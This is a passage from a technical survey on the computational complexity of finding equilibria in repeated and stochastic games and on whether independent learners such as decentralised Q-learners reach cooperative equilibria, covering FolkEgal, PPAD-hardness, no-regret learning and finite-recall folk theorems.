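1. Solve a zero-sum stochastic game for each player. This gives the player's minmax payoff, a defensive policy that secures it, and an attack policy with which the other player can enforce it.
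2. Find the joint plan that is best for player 1 if both players work towards that goal, and call its payoff vector R. Do the same for player 2 and call the result L.
3. If player 1's advantage at R is no larger than player 2's, R is the egalitarian point, because player 1 cannot get more anywhere. The same goes for L with the players swapped.
4. Otherwise, search between L and R. Choose a weight w at which both have the same weighted total, w times player 1's payoff plus 1 − w times player 2's. Find the joint plan that maximises this total. If it beats L and R, it replaces whichever of them favours the same player, and the search repeats.
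5. When no plan improves on L and R, alternate between them over the rounds in the proportion that makes the two advantages equal.
6. Add the threats. If either player departs from the plan, the other switches to the attack policy.

Step 4 is fast because it treats the two players as a single decision-maker who controls both and collects the weighted total of their payoffs. That decision-maker faces a Markov decision process, which a computer can solve in polynomial time. Each pass at least halves the area that could still contain a better point, so the number of passes grows only with the logarithm of 1/ε, where ε is the error the planner accepts. The result is an ε-equilibrium, in which no player can gain more than ε by deviating. An exact equilibrium of a stochastic game can require numbers with infinitely many digits.

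Munoz de Cote and Littman tried the algorithm on five small grid games with δ = 0.95. In one of them, player A can reach a nearby goal only if player B gives way. The search ended with L = (32.13, 42.13) and R = (85, −10). In R, B steps aside and earns nothing for it. Playing R in about a tenth of the rounds and L in the rest gives each player 37.2.

Another of the grids is modelled on the prisoner's dilemma. Each player can head for a shared goal in the centre or a private goal further out, and going to the centre is better whatever the other does. If both do so, they average 46.5 each, which is also the result of a competing method that computes a correlated equilibrium state by state. FolkEgal gave 88.8. In its solution, one player walks to the shared goal and waits beside it until the other reaches its private goal, and they swap roles in alternate rounds. This is slightly better than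 sending both players to their private goals, which is the solution Munoz de Cote and Littman had expected.

These results depend on the repeated rounds and the average-payoff criterion. A gain from cheating in one round doesn't change a player's average over infinitely many rounds, so the threat works at every δ. For example, in the donation game at δ = 0.2, neither of the cooperative Markov policies is an equilibrium in a single endless game. With repeated rounds that each start in the good state, two players who always help earn 2.5 per round, while a player who defects gains once and then gets 0 in every later round.

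Because the game restarts each round, the irreversible changes that cause trouble for the folk theorem also last only until the round ends. A fishery that collapses in one round is full again in the next. Players can also even out an unequal result by swapping roles in the next round. In a single endless game, a planner can calculate minmax payoffs and weighted totals in the same way, but must check separately that the players are patient enough and that the threats work from every state the game might reach.

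FolkEgal guarantees a Nash equilibrium, which is weaker than subgame perfection. A player who has to punish the other forever may lower its own payoff by doing so, and the algorithm does not compensate it.

### Three or more players

Every finite game has a Nash equilibrium, so the computational problem is to find one. PPAD is a class of search problems that always have a solution. A program could find a solution by following a path through a graph from one known end to another end, but the path may be exponentially long. A problem is PPAD-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in PPAD, and PPAD-complete if it is also in PPAD.

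Finding a Nash equilibrium of a one-shot game is PPAD-complete even with two players. *The Myth of the Folk Theorem* (Borgs, Chayes and colleagues, 2007) proved that finding one in a repeated game with three or more players is in general no easier, even though the folk theorem adds many equilibria to the ones that repeat a one-shot equilibrium forever.

The first obstacle is computing the threats. With three players, two of them have to hold the third to the minmax payoff, and each randomises independently. Borgs and colleagues showed that even approximating this payoff is NP-hard, by turning a graph-colouring problem into a game. The two punishers each name a node of a graph and one of three colours for it. The third player wins by guessing which node a particular punisher named, and also wins if the punishers give one node two colours or give neighbouring nodes the same colour. If the graph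 has n nodes and a valid colouring exists, the punishers can each pick a node at random and name its colour in that colouring, which holds the third player to a winning probability of 1/n. If no valid colouring exists, the punishers will sometimes contradict each other, and the third player can do better. Anyone who could calculate the minmax payoff precisely enough could therefore tell whether the graph has a valid colouring.

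Borgs and colleagues also rule out a general method for a planner to find an equilibrium that does not rely on minmax threats. Their proof adds a player to any one-shot game G, called the *kibitzer* after an onlooker who gives unwanted advice. At each step, the original players choose actions as in G, and the kibitzer names one of them and suggests a different action. The named player pays the kibitzer whatever the player would have gained by switching to that action. If switching would have left the player worse off, the kibitzer pays the player the difference. The other players receive nothing.

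For example, let G be the good state of the donation game, played once. If both players help, the kibitzer can name player 1 and suggest defecting. Player 1 would have earned 3 instead of 2 by defecting, so player 1 pays the kibitzer 1. If both players defect, the kibitzer cannot profit from any suggestion.

When this game is repeated forever, the payments always add up to zero, and every player can secure at least 0. An original player can do so by playing a best response in G to the others' current probabilities. The kibitzer can do so by naming player 1 and drawing the suggestion from player 1's current probabilities. Every player therefore averages exactly 0 in every equilibrium.

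Suppose that at some step the original players' probabilities were not a Nash equilibrium of G. One of them would have a better action, and the kibitzer could suggest it, collect the gain and copy player 1 from then on. The kibitzer would then average more than 0, which is impossible in equilibrium. So in every equilibrium of the repeated game, the original players play a Nash equilibrium of G at every step they reach, whatever the discount factor. A program that could find an equilibrium of the repeated game would therefore also find one of G.

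Solving G is PPAD-hard even when G has only two players, and the construction adds one player, so three players are enough to make the repeated game hard. Starting from a one-player G gives a two-player repeated game, but solving a one-player G only requires choosing the best action, which is easy. The construction therefore doesn't show that two-player repeated games are hard, which is consistent with Littman and Stone's algorithm for solving them.

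The hardness result holds even when all payoffs are −1, 0 or 1. It also covers approximate equilibria, as long as neither the permitted error nor 1 − δ shrinks faster than some power of 1/n, where n is the number of actions. Because a repeated game is a stochastic game with one state, computing an equilibrium is also hard in stochastic games with three or more players.

The kibitzer's game is a strange example to set against the folk theorem, because nobody in it can gain from cooperation. The only feasible payoff vector that gives everyone at least their minmax payoff is zero for all, so Dutta's theorem does not guarantee anything here. Borgs and colleagues address this objection by giving every player an extra option that slightly lowers everyone else's payoff without lowering their own. This pushes the minmax payoffs below 0 and makes some gain from cooperation possible. The problem remains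 hard, but the minmax payoffs fall by less than half of ε, the error that the proof allows. In the donation game, by contrast, mutual help yields 2 more per step than mutual defection.

### Players with secrets

Halpern, Pass and Seeman (2013), in *The Truth Behind the Myth of the Folk Theorem*, accept this proof but change the model of the players. Borgs and colleagues require an equilibrium to withstand any deviation, even one that would take a computer centuries to compute. Halpern and colleagues consider only deviations that a polynomial-time program could carry out. They also let players remember the results of their own earlier calculations and coin tosses, whereas Borgs and colleagues' programs use only the public history of play.

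With these changes, and the assumption that secure public-key encryption exists, a planner can find an ε-equilibrium of a repeated game in polynomial time for any fixed number of players. The policies have three stages:

1. The players repeat a fixed sequence of actions.
2. If someone deviates, the others secretly agree on a random number. They have no separate channel, so they send encrypted messages through their moves in the game, which the deviator sees but cannot read.
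3. They feed the number into a pseudorandom function, whose output looks random to anyone without the number, and use it to coordinate their punishment forever.

The shared secret removes the difficulty in the colouring game because it lets the two punishers always name compatible nodes and colours, whereas they might contradict each other if they randomised independently. Linear programming, a standard fast method, finds the best coordinated punishment. Coordination also helps against the kibitzer, because the two original players can secretly draw their actions from a joint distribution under which neither would do better on average by switching to any fixed action. The kibitzer then has no profitable suggestion.

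Halpern and colleagues also construct a version of subgame-perfect equilibrium for such players. As in Fudenberg and Maskin's proof, the punishment has to end after a while so that nobody prefers to skip it. For every public key, some short program has the matching secret key built in, and a player who switched to that program could read the encrypted messages. The players replace their keys regularly so that knowing one is of little use.

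The two papers model different players, so they do not contradict each other. For a planner who writes software, it is realistic to assume that players have memory and limited computing power. But the resulting policies have to run a cryptographic protocol by helping and defecting in the right order, which is much more complicated than "help until somebody defects".

### Policies that use only the current state

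A planner might prefer Markov policies because they are short to write down and easy to check. If all the other players use fixed Markov policies, the remaining player faces a Markov decision process, and solving it shows whether that player can gain by deviating. Doing this once for each player is enough to check a proposed equilibrium. Finding an equilibrium is harder, because one-shot games are a special case of stochastic games, and finding a Nash equilibrium is already PPAD-hard for them.

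In one-shot games, planners can avoid this hardness by accepting a weaker kind of equilibrium, called a *coarse correlated equilibrium*, which includes every Nash equilibrium. It is a probability distribution over joint actions. Each player receives their part of a joint action drawn from the distribution, and no player can gain on average by deciding in advance to play something else while the others follow their parts. In the Stag Hunt, suppose a coin toss sends both hunters after stag (4 each) or both after hare (2 each), for an average of 3. If the other hunter follows the coin, always hunting stag averages 2, because a lone stag hunter gets 0, and always hunting hare averages 2.5, because a lone hare hunter gets 3. Neither hunter therefore gains by ignoring the coin. Linear programming quickly finds a coarse correlated equilibrium in any one-shot game given as a payoff table.

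*The Complexity of Markov Equilibrium in Stochastic Games* (Daskalakis, Golowich and Zhang, 2023) showed that this shortcut fails when there are several states. Computing a stationary Markov coarse correlated equilibrium, in which the device uses the same distribution every time the game visits a given state, is PPAD-hard with only two players and δ = 1/2, even if the planner accepts a fixed error. For one-shot games with two players, a fixed error makes the problem easier, and *Pure-Circuit* (2022) notes that an approximation scheme runs in quasi-polynomial time, which is only somewhat slower than polynomial.

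The games in their proof are turn-based, meaning that in each state only one player's action affects the rewards and the next state. The device then has nothing to coordinate, so a coarse correlated equilibrium amounts to a Nash equilibrium. Daskalakis and colleagues show that these are hard to find by building games that imitate electronic circuits. The probability that a player picks action 1 in a given state represents the value on a wire, and the rewards make it unprofitable to choose a probability that breaks a gate's rule. Finding an equilibrium therefore means finding values that satisfy every gate at once, which is PPAD-complete when the wires can run in loops.

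This left open whether the hardness came from players taking turns to control the game. Farina, Kontogiannis and colleagues (July 2026) proved in *The Complexity of Computing Coarse Correlated Equilibria in Markov Games* that it does not. Computing a stationary Markov coarse correlated equilibrium is PPAD-complete even when one player alone controls the transitions in every state and both players affect the rewards. This holds with two players and two actions each, for any fixed δ of at least 1/16.

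Their construction also uses circuits. Each wire has its own state, in which the second player copies the controller's action because matching it earns 1. The controller earns 1 whenever the second player picks action 1, so the controller's own action directly affects its payoff only through where the game goes next. In a NOT gate, which turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, action 0 leads to the state of the input wire and action 1 leads to a final state worth 1/2. If the input is 1, its state is worth at least 45/64 to the controller, so the controller picks action 0. If the input is 0, its state is worth at most 19/64, so the controller picks action 1. The second player copies the choice, so the output is the opposite of the input.

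In both papers, the hardness results for constant error are unconditional when the equilibrium must hold from every state. When it must hold only on average over the starting states, the results depend on an unproved conjecture that even satisfying most of a circuit's gates is PPAD-hard. Without the conjecture, hardness in this second case is proved only for errors that shrink as the game grows.

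Small changes to the permitted policies make the problem easy again. Farina and colleagues point out that in their single-controller games, a planner can efficiently find a coarse correlated equilibrium if the players draw one shared random number at the start and use it to choose their policies for the whole game. Another change, which works in any stochastic game, is to let the device's distribution vary with the step number. Rewards after about log(1/ε)/(1 − δ) steps (46 steps at δ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01) hardly matter, so the planner can cut the game off there, solve the last step, and work backwards.

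Working backwards in the donation game produces defection at each of those steps, as it does whenever the last step is known. A quick method for finding some equilibrium may therefore find a bad one, even at a δ where always helping is a strict equilibrium.

Finding a good equilibrium can be harder than finding any equilibrium. Gilboa and Zemel (1989), cited by Borgs and colleagues, showed that it is NP-hard to decide whether a two-player one-shot game has a Nash equilibrium in which neither player gets a negative payoff. Two-player repeated games avoid this difficulty because the planner can choose the target payoffs first and then enforce them with threats.

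### PPAD after autumn 2026

The hardness results above assume that PPAD-complete problems have no polynomial-time algorithm, which nobody has proved. In autumn 2026, AI systems settled several old questions about what computers can do efficiently.

The result closest to this subject was the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs time that grows exponentially with the number of variables n. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a list of short logical conditions. OpenAI's proof gives a faster algorithm, and Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) reports its running time as about 2 to the power n log log n/√(log n), up to constants in the exponent. That is less than exponential but grows much faster than any polynomial. The algorithm makes no practical difference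 to a planner. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that it is an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses.

The PPAD results described here still hold because they do not rely on the Exponential Time Hypothesis. They show that a fast algorithm for equilibria would give a fast algorithm for everything in PPAD. In a related result, Braverman, Ko and Weinstein (2015), in *Approximating the best Nash Equilibrium*, used the hypothesis to argue that even an approximate equilibrium with a high total payoff takes more than polynomial time to find in two-player one-shot games. With the hypothesis refuted, their argument no longer rules out a faster method, but the refutation does not provide one.

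A proof that P = NP would make PPAD problems easy, because a computer can check proposed solutions to them quickly. None of the autumn's results suggests that P = NP. Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) lists a proof of the unique games conjecture and a faster method for multiplying matrices among OpenAI's October results, but judges that none of the October work brings an answer to P versus NP closer. Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) describes how Anthropic and OpenAI both proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP, in November. That result shows that a certain algebraic calculation is hard, but it has no direct bearing on PPAD. Even a proof of P ≠ NP would leave open whether PPAD problems are hard.

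### Hard games and social dilemmas

PPAD-hardness is a worst-case result. If the usual assumption is right, no fast algorithm works for every game of a given kind, but some of those games may still be easy, so the result does not show that a particular social dilemma is hard.

In the donation game, a planner can find a cooperative equilibrium by checking the four Markov policies by hand. The games in the hardness proofs are built to be difficult, with circuits in which every value depends on others, or a kibitzer who penalizes every mistake. A typical social dilemma has a simpler structure and offers much larger gains from cooperation.

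The planner often has a ready-made punishment as well. Permanent defection is an equilibrium of a repeated prisoner's dilemma with any number of players, so the planner can threaten it without solving the NP-hard problem of finding minmax payoffs. Borgs and colleagues found that this problem is NP-hard even in symmetric games with three players. But they also showed that a planner can approximate minmax payoffs efficiently when each player has a small, fixed number of actions and cares only about how many others choose each one. Many models of shared resources have this form, with each player choosing whether to show restraint.

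For the larger dilemmas used in experiments, the number of states is a more immediate obstacle than PPAD. FolkEgal runs in time polynomial in the number of states, but a field of 50 patches, each with or without an apple, has 2^50 states, more than a million billion, before counting the players' positions. A planner cannot list that many states in a table, even for a two-player game whose cooperative solution is obvious to an observer.

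## Can any independent learning rule always reach an equilibrium?

Learning rules that adjust smoothly and gradually fail to reach an equilibrium in some games, whatever their details. Random trial and error reaches approximate equilibria in many more games, but it can be extremely slow, and for games with several states the proofs cover only certain classes. The donation game belongs to one of those classes, but agents that reach an equilibrium in it may still end up defecting permanently.

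### Learning without the other players' payoffs

A learning rule is *uncoupled* if a player's updates do not depend on the other players' payoffs. *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018) describes each player as choosing a strategy using only their own payoffs and the history of play. In the donation game, an uncoupled player may see everything its partner does, but it does not know that its help is worth 3 to the partner in the good state. Independent learners don't see the partner's actions either, and game theorists call their rules *radically uncoupled* or *payoff-based*.

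In 2003, Hart and Mas-Colell proved that no rule in a large class of uncoupled rules reaches equilibrium in every game. *Stinespring's Dilation, Universal-NOT, and Limitations of Quantum Uncoupled Learning* (2026) restates their theorem for players who adjust their action probabilities continuously. Each player's adjustment may depend only on everyone's current probabilities and that player's own payoffs, and it must vary smoothly with the probabilities. Small disturbances from the equilibrium must also die out exponentially. Under these conditions, there are families of games in which every game has a single Nash equilibrium, but no rule converges to equilibrium in every game in the family.

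Three players in a circle are enough to show why. Suppose each chooses action 1 or 2 and wants to differ from the next player. Player i earns a_i for playing 1 when the next player plays 2, earns 1 for playing 2 when the next player plays 1, and earns nothing if they match. Three players with two actions cannot all differ from their neighbours, so the only equilibrium involves randomising. Player i is willing to randomise only if the next player chooses action 1 with probability

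a_i / (1 + a_i)

Each player's equilibrium behaviour therefore depends on the previous player's payoffs, not on their own payoffs. If a₁ rises from 1 to 1.5, player 2 has to move from 50% to 60%, even though player 2's payoffs have not changed.

Player 2 cannot see a₁, and every probability around 50% is player 2's equilibrium probability for some value of a₁. For play to stay at each of these equilibria, player 2's rule must prescribe no movement at any of those probabilities while the other two players stay at theirs. Near the equilibrium, then, player 2's adjustment does not respond to player 2's own probability, and the same is true of the other players. The 3-by-3 matrix of how each player's adjustment responds to each player's probability therefore has zeros on its diagonal. Stability requires every eigenvalue of this matrix to have a negative real part, but the eigenvalues add up to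 the sum of the diagonal, which is zero, so their real parts can't all be negative.

This argument does not rule out learning to cooperate in a social dilemma. It relies on an equilibrium in which the players must randomise with exactly the right probabilities, whereas "always help" is a strict equilibrium of the donation game and involves no randomising. It also assumes that the players remember only their current probabilities. *Higher-Order Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium* (2023) recounts how players with some extra internal memory can converge in Hart and Mas-Colell's example while remaining uncoupled. But it proves that for each payoff-based rule of this more general type, there is another game whose only equilibrium is mixed and is unstable under that rule.

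### When the payoffs are no secret

Milionis, Papadimitriou, Piliouras and Spendlove proved in *Nash, Conley, and Computation* (2022) that in some games no continuous-time or discrete-time dynamics converge to the Nash equilibria, even if the learning rule uses everyone's payoffs. The result also covers approximate equilibria.

If the equilibria of a game form a closed loop in the space of all mixed strategies, no continuous learning rule can carry every starting point to the loop at a uniform pace. The obstacle is topological, because the space of mixed strategies has no holes and a solid shape cannot be deformed into a ring without tearing it.

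Such a game is *degenerate*, meaning roughly that ties between payoffs leave it with a continuum of equilibria. The theorem requires both degeneracy and the uniform pace. In nondegenerate games, some rules always converge. One moves the players straight towards a chosen equilibrium from almost everywhere. Another divides the strategy space into regions and moves the players towards a different equilibrium in each.

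These rules are not much use to a learner, because someone has to find the equilibrium before anyone can move towards it. *Homological Barriers to Stable Learning of First-Order Nash Equilibria* (2026) mentions recent work on this computational difficulty. Call a rule *locally tractable* if a computer can calculate each step in polynomial time, however many steps it takes to converge. Complexity theorists have proved three results about locally tractable rules:

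- A rule that heads straight for one equilibrium in every game would imply P = PPAD, so a computer could find Nash equilibria in polynomial time.
- A rule that divides the space into regions would imply NP = RP, so randomised programs could solve every NP problem in polynomial time.
- A rule that comes with an equally tractable measure of progress, which falls at every step, would imply that PPAD equals CLS, a class of problems that theorists believe is smaller.

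They conjecture, but have not proved, that any locally tractable rule that converges in every nondegenerate game would imply P = PPAD. They also show why a proof may be hard to find. The natural approach is to treat the rule as a black box, query its next step from a polynomial number of points, and compute an equilibrium from the results. This approach cannot succeed in general if P ≠ PPAD, because an adversary can answer every query using a well-known, easily computed rule, then construct a convergent rule that fits all the answers.

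### No-regret learning

Agents could aim for something easier than a Nash equilibrium. An agent's *regret* is the difference between what it earned and what the best single policy would have earned if everyone else had behaved exactly as they did. If the agents play K episodes of a game and use the joint policy π^k in episode k, agent i's regret is

max over π_i of Σ_k [ V_i(π_i, π^k_−i) − V_i(π^k) ]

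where V_i is agent i's expected reward in an episode and π^k_−i is what the others used. The agent is a *no-regret* learner if its average regret per episode shrinks to zero.

When a game has only one state, independent learners can easily reach an equilibrium. *Hardness of Independent Learning and Sparse Equilibrium Computation in Markov Games* (Foster, Golowich and Kakade, 2023) explains that simple algorithms keep a player's regret over K rounds to the order of √K, however the other players behave. One such algorithm is Hedge, which shifts probability towards actions that have done well. If every player uses an algorithm of this kind, their average play approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium, in which no player gains on average by committing in advance to something else.

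In a one-state prisoner's dilemma, though, no-regret learning leads to defection. Suppose the players stay in the good state of the donation game and treat each step as an episode. Defecting always earns 1 more than helping, so an agent's regret equals the number of times it has helped. The share of steps on which a no-regret learner helps must therefore approach zero. This regret calculation takes the partner's past actions as given and ignores any response the partner would have made to a defection.

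With several states, even achieving no regret becomes hard. Foster and colleagues asked whether an efficient algorithm can guarantee it for every agent when all of them run the algorithm independently. Agents in their games play episodes of a fixed length and compare their earnings with those of every possible policy, including policies that remember earlier steps of the episode. They prove three negative results:

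| Setting | What they rule out | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Two players with Markov policies | A polynomial-time algorithm | P ≠ PPAD |
| Three players with any policies | A polynomial-time algorithm | Randomised programs cannot solve all PPAD problems in polynomial time |
| Many players in an unknown game | Learning from fewer episodes than a number exponential in the number of players | None |

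These results hold even if one central program chooses every player's policy, so a lack of communication during learning is not the main problem. The program still has to produce a reasonably short list of joint policies, one per episode, and within each policy the players randomise independently. A player who remembers the earlier steps of an episode can work out which policies on the list the others are probably using, predict their next actions and exploit them. In the games that Foster and colleagues construct, a list rules out this exploitation only if it contains play close to a Nash equilibrium of a one-shot game, which is hard to find. Their proof borrows techniques from Borgs and colleagues' work on the hardness of repeated games.

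Agents can avoid the difficulty if they share random numbers. In V-learning, they learn independently and then use a common random draw to coordinate on a coarse correlated equilibrium. But Foster and colleagues' result implies that the policies the agents use while learning do not guarantee low regret.

Discounting makes the problem somewhat easier. Yorulmaz, Aydın and Başar (2026), in *Independent Reinforcement Learning in Discounted Markov Games*, give an independent learning algorithm that reaches an approximate coarse correlated equilibrium in quasi-polynomial time for any fixed δ. It works because rewards beyond some number of steps H barely matter. The error that they guarantee after K episodes shrinks in proportion to

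K^(−3/(3H+1))

This is slow for patient players, who need a large H. At δ = 0.9, H = 46 is enough for an accuracy of about 0.01, but bringing the bound down to 0.1 then takes more than 10^46 episodes, ignoring constants. Yorulmaz and colleagues also prove that no polynomial-time method exists if the path-following problem that defines PPAD takes exponential time. That assumption is separate from the Exponential Time Hypothesis for 3-SAT.

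### Regret testing

Foster and Young proposed *regret testing*, a method that relies on random search. Each agent keeps its policy fixed for a long period and occasionally tries other actions. At the end of the period, it checks whether any alternative would have earned noticeably more. If so, it picks a new policy at random; otherwise, it keeps the old one.

*Asynchronous Decentralized Q-Learning* (Yongacoglu, Arslan and Yüksel, 2023) describes the reasoning that most convergence proofs for such methods share. When the agents are not at an equilibrium, they have at least some minimum chance of reaching one within a fixed number of periods. At an equilibrium, no agent has a better alternative, so they leave only if an agent misjudges its options, which happens less often when periods are longer. The share of time they spend at equilibrium depends on the ratio of these two probabilities. For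 example, if the agents have a 1% chance per period of reaching an equilibrium and a 0.01% chance of leaving, they spend about 99% of periods at one.

Hart and Mas-Colell's theorem does not apply here because the agents jump between policies instead of adjusting them smoothly. However, *Communication complexity of approximate Nash equilibria* (2016) proves that, for some fixed error, any uncoupled rule needs a number of rounds exponential in the number of players to reach an approximate Nash equilibrium, even if each player has only two actions. With two players, the corresponding lower bound is only polynomial in the number of actions, so it is not an obstacle in a game as small as the donation game.

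Random search can also work when there are several states. In *Satisficing Paths and Independent Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Stochastic Games* (Yongacoglu, Arslan and Yüksel, 2021), an agent keeps its policy if no alternative would earn it more than ε extra. Otherwise it may draw a new policy from a finite grid that includes randomised policies. Yongacoglu and colleagues prove that in symmetric games with any number of players, the agents are at an approximate equilibrium with high probability if the grid is fine enough and the periods are long enough.

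The donation game is symmetric, so this guarantee covers it. If the grid allows helping probabilities of 0, 0.1, 0.2, ..., 1, each player has 11 options in each state and 121 policies in total, which makes 14,641 pairs of policies. Each additional state multiplies the number of pairs by 121, so blind search soon becomes impractical.

### Decentralised Q-learning

Agents can search much faster if they move to policies that their experience suggests are good. Arslan and Yüksel (2015), in *Decentralized Q-Learning for Stochastic Teams and Games*, combine regret testing's long periods with ordinary Q-learning:

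1. Each agent starts with any Markov policy that does not randomise.
2. During an *exploration phase* of many steps, the agent follows this policy with probability 1 − ρ and otherwise picks an action at random. It updates a Q-table after every step but does not change its policy.
3. At the end of the phase, the agent uses the table to list its near-best replies. These are the policies whose action in every state has a Q-value within a small tolerance of the best.
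4. If its current policy is on the list, the agent keeps it. If not, the agent still keeps it with probability λ, called *inertia*, and otherwise switches to a random policy on the list.
5. The next phase begins.

Keeping the policies fixed during each phase removes the non-stationarity that undermines independent Q-learning. Each agent's partners choose actions with fixed probabilities, so the agent faces an ordinary Markov decision process. Watkins and Dayan's convergence theorem then applies, and a long enough phase gives accurate Q-values.

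Inertia prevents the agents from endlessly switching policies at the same time. Suppose one player in the donation game always helps and the other always defects, with δ above 1/2. Each player's best reply is to copy the other, so if both switch at once they exchange policies, and they could do so forever. With inertia, sooner or later only one of them switches and their policies match.

Arslan and Yüksel prove convergence for *weakly acyclic* games, where players can get from any combination of non-randomising Markov policies to an equilibrium by switching one at a time to strict best replies. The theorem also requires that joint play can lead from any state to any other, and that the tolerance and ρ are small but positive. With long enough phases, the probability of being at an equilibrium then gets as close to 1 as desired. If the phases also lengthen quickly enough, the agents permanently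 settle on one equilibrium with probability 1.

Games in which all players have the same rewards are weakly acyclic, and so is the donation game when δ is above 1/2. The game with three players in a circle is not weakly acyclic, because it has no equilibrium without randomising.

Arslan and Yüksel tested the algorithm on a prisoner's dilemma with two states. In both states, the payoffs are those of a donation game with a benefit of 2 and a cost of 1. The state is a noisy record of the last step. If both players cooperated, the next state is 1 with probability 0.7, and otherwise it is 2 with probability 0.7. If the players are patient and errors in the record are rare enough, this game has two Markov perfect equilibria. In one, both players cooperate in state 1 and defect in state 2, and in the other, both always defect.

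They set ρ to 0.1 and λ to 0.5 and ran 1,000 policy updates from each of the 16 possible pairs of starting policies. They also ran an idealised version in which the players always know their exact best replies. The table shows how often the learners were at either equilibrium, and how often they had the same policies as the idealised players.

| Steps per phase | At an equilibrium | Same policies as the idealised players |
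|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.8% | 12.5% |
| 100 | 92.8% | 63.0% |
| 1,000 | 99.4% | 68.8% |
| 50,000 | 99.8% | 97.1% |

The agents rarely stayed at equilibrium when phases were short, because they acted on poor estimates, but they were at equilibrium almost all the time with 1,000 steps per phase.

The published error probability of 0.3 does not fit these results. Call the error probability e. If both players follow the cooperative policy, being in state 1 instead of state 2 is worth 1/(1 − (1 − 2e)δ) to each of them. A player who defects in state 1 gains 1 and lowers the chance that the next state is 1 by 1 − 2e. The loss outweighs the gain only if

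(1 − 2e)δ > 1/2

so e must be below 1/4. At e = 0.3, permanent defection is the only equilibrium in non-randomising Markov policies at any δ, and the learners and the idealised players would both have ended up there. With 1,000 steps per phase, however, the learners were almost always at an equilibrium but matched the idealised players only 69% of the time. This could happen only if there were at least two equilibria, so the published value is probably a misprint.

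The original algorithm also requires all agents to start and end their phases together, which is a form of coordination. Yongacoglu and colleagues removed this requirement in their 2023 paper by keeping the learning rate constant, which lets an agent forget outdated experience if a partner changes policy mid-phase. Enough inertia also makes such changes rare. With suitable parameters, the agents still reach an equilibrium of a weakly acyclic game with high probability.

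### Some equilibrium or a cooperative one?

Arslan and Yüksel do not report how often the runs ended in each equilibrium, but we can calculate it for the idealised players when the error probability is low enough for cooperation to be an equilibrium. The best reply to the cooperative policy is then the same policy, and the best reply to each of the other three is always to defect. If neither player starts with the cooperative policy, both end up defecting. If exactly one does, as in 6 of the 16 starting pairs, they are equally likely to end up cooperating or defecting. If both do, they keep cooperating. The players therefore end up cooperating in an average of 4 of 16 cases, or 25%.

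The same calculation for the two-state donation game, with δ above 1/2, gives better odds because more of its policies are equilibria:

| Final policy of both players | Share of the 16 starting pairs |
|---|---|
| Always defect | 50% |
| Help in A, defect in B | 25% |
| Always help | 25% |

Even in the middle row, cooperation mostly fails in practice because the agents keep exploring. With ρ = 0.1, each agent deviates from its policy on 5% of steps. Two agents that help in A and defect in B therefore leave the good state with a probability of about 10% per step. They return from the poor state only if both happen to help at once, which has a probability of 0.25% per step. They spend about 2.5% of their time in the good state, although at δ = 0.9 neither would gain by switching to another policy.

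More accurate learning does not improve these odds. An agent in this algorithm changes its policy only if it would earn more by changing alone, and when every agent always defects, none of them would. Longer phases therefore make the agents better at recognising that they are at an equilibrium, even a bad one, and staying there.

Continuing noise can even favour the worse outcome. According to Garrido-Merchán, noisy independent learners select the *risk-dominant* equilibrium rather than the one with the highest payoff, which a planner would choose. In a symmetric game with two actions, the risk-dominant equilibrium is the one whose action does better against a partner who is equally likely to take either action. In the Stag Hunt described earlier, both hunt hare in this equilibrium, so two hunters who learn this way tend to get half the payoff they could have had.

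## Do independent Q-learners stay at a cooperative equilibrium once near it?

Independent Q-learners that start close enough to a strict equilibrium tend to keep its policies, as long as they learn slowly and explore little. This applies to both cooperative equilibria and permanent defection. But agents that keep a cooperative policy can still cooperate little, because under some of these policies a single exploratory defection stops cooperation for hundreds of steps.

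Arslan and Yüksel obtained their convergence result by making agents hold their policies fixed during long phases, whereas ordinary Q-learners can change policy after any step. Askenazi-Golan and colleagues proved the closest result to a folk theorem for ordinary Q-learners.

### Policies with finite recall

The folk theorem lets players respond to the entire history of play, but a Q-learner can't do this because its table needs a finite number of rows. Askenazi-Golan and colleagues therefore let each agent recall only the last ℓ steps of a repeated game and treat each possible record of those steps as a state. With two players and two actions each, there are 4 possible records of one step and over a million of ten steps.

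The folk theorem does not obviously hold when players have bounded memory. *The Bounded Memory Folk Theorem* (Barlo, Carmona and Sabourian, working paper, 2011) gives an example in which longer memory does not help. Two players in a prisoner's dilemma plan to take turns exploiting each other and to defect forever after any departure from the plan. Suppose they remember the last M steps, and the only departure they remember is in the oldest of these. Under the plan, both should now defect. But if the player whose turn it is to be exploited cooperates instead, the departure drops out of memory and the players go back to taking turns. That player gains more from going back to taking turns than it loses by being exploited for one step, so it won't carry out the punishment, and the threat fails for every finite M.

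*Bounded memory Folk Theorem* (Barlo, Carmona and Sabourian, 2016) proves that sufficiently patient players with finite recall can approximate any feasible payoff vector that gives each player more than the *pure minmax* payoff, which is the lowest payoff the others can hold a player to without randomising. The proof builds signal sequences into each plan. The players repeat these short patterns of actions every so often, so that anyone who sees the recent past can tell which plan is under way and who last deviated.

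Askenazi-Golan and colleagues make these equilibria strict by lengthening each punishment by one step. This adds at most n + 5 steps to the recall that n players need.

### A local folk theorem for Q-learning

Let π* be a strict subgame-perfect equilibrium with finite recall whose payoffs are close to a target vector u. Write Q* for the agents' correct Q-values when everyone follows π*, and π(Q) for the greedy policies that a set of Q-tables produces. In Theorem 4.1, Askenazi-Golan and colleagues prove that for any η > 0, however small, there is a region around Q* such that agents whose tables start inside it satisfy

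Pr[ π(Q_t) = π(Q*) at every step t ] ≥ 1 − η

if their learning rates are low enough. With the same probability, the agents' expected discounted payoffs from the first step onwards are close to u. Since u can be almost any payoff vector that the finite-recall folk theorem allows, there is a basin of attraction for nearly every outcome, good or bad.

Let ξ be the smallest margin, over all agents and all records of recent play, by which the value of the prescribed action exceeds that of the next best one. The proof requires a strict equilibrium so that ξ is positive. Suppose every table entry starts within ξ/4 of its correct value. As long as every entry's error stays below ξ/2, each agent still ranks its equilibrium action highest and keeps choosing it. Each agent then faces a fixed environment, and its updates do not increase its largest error, because they multiply errors in the value of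 the next state by δ, which is less than 1.

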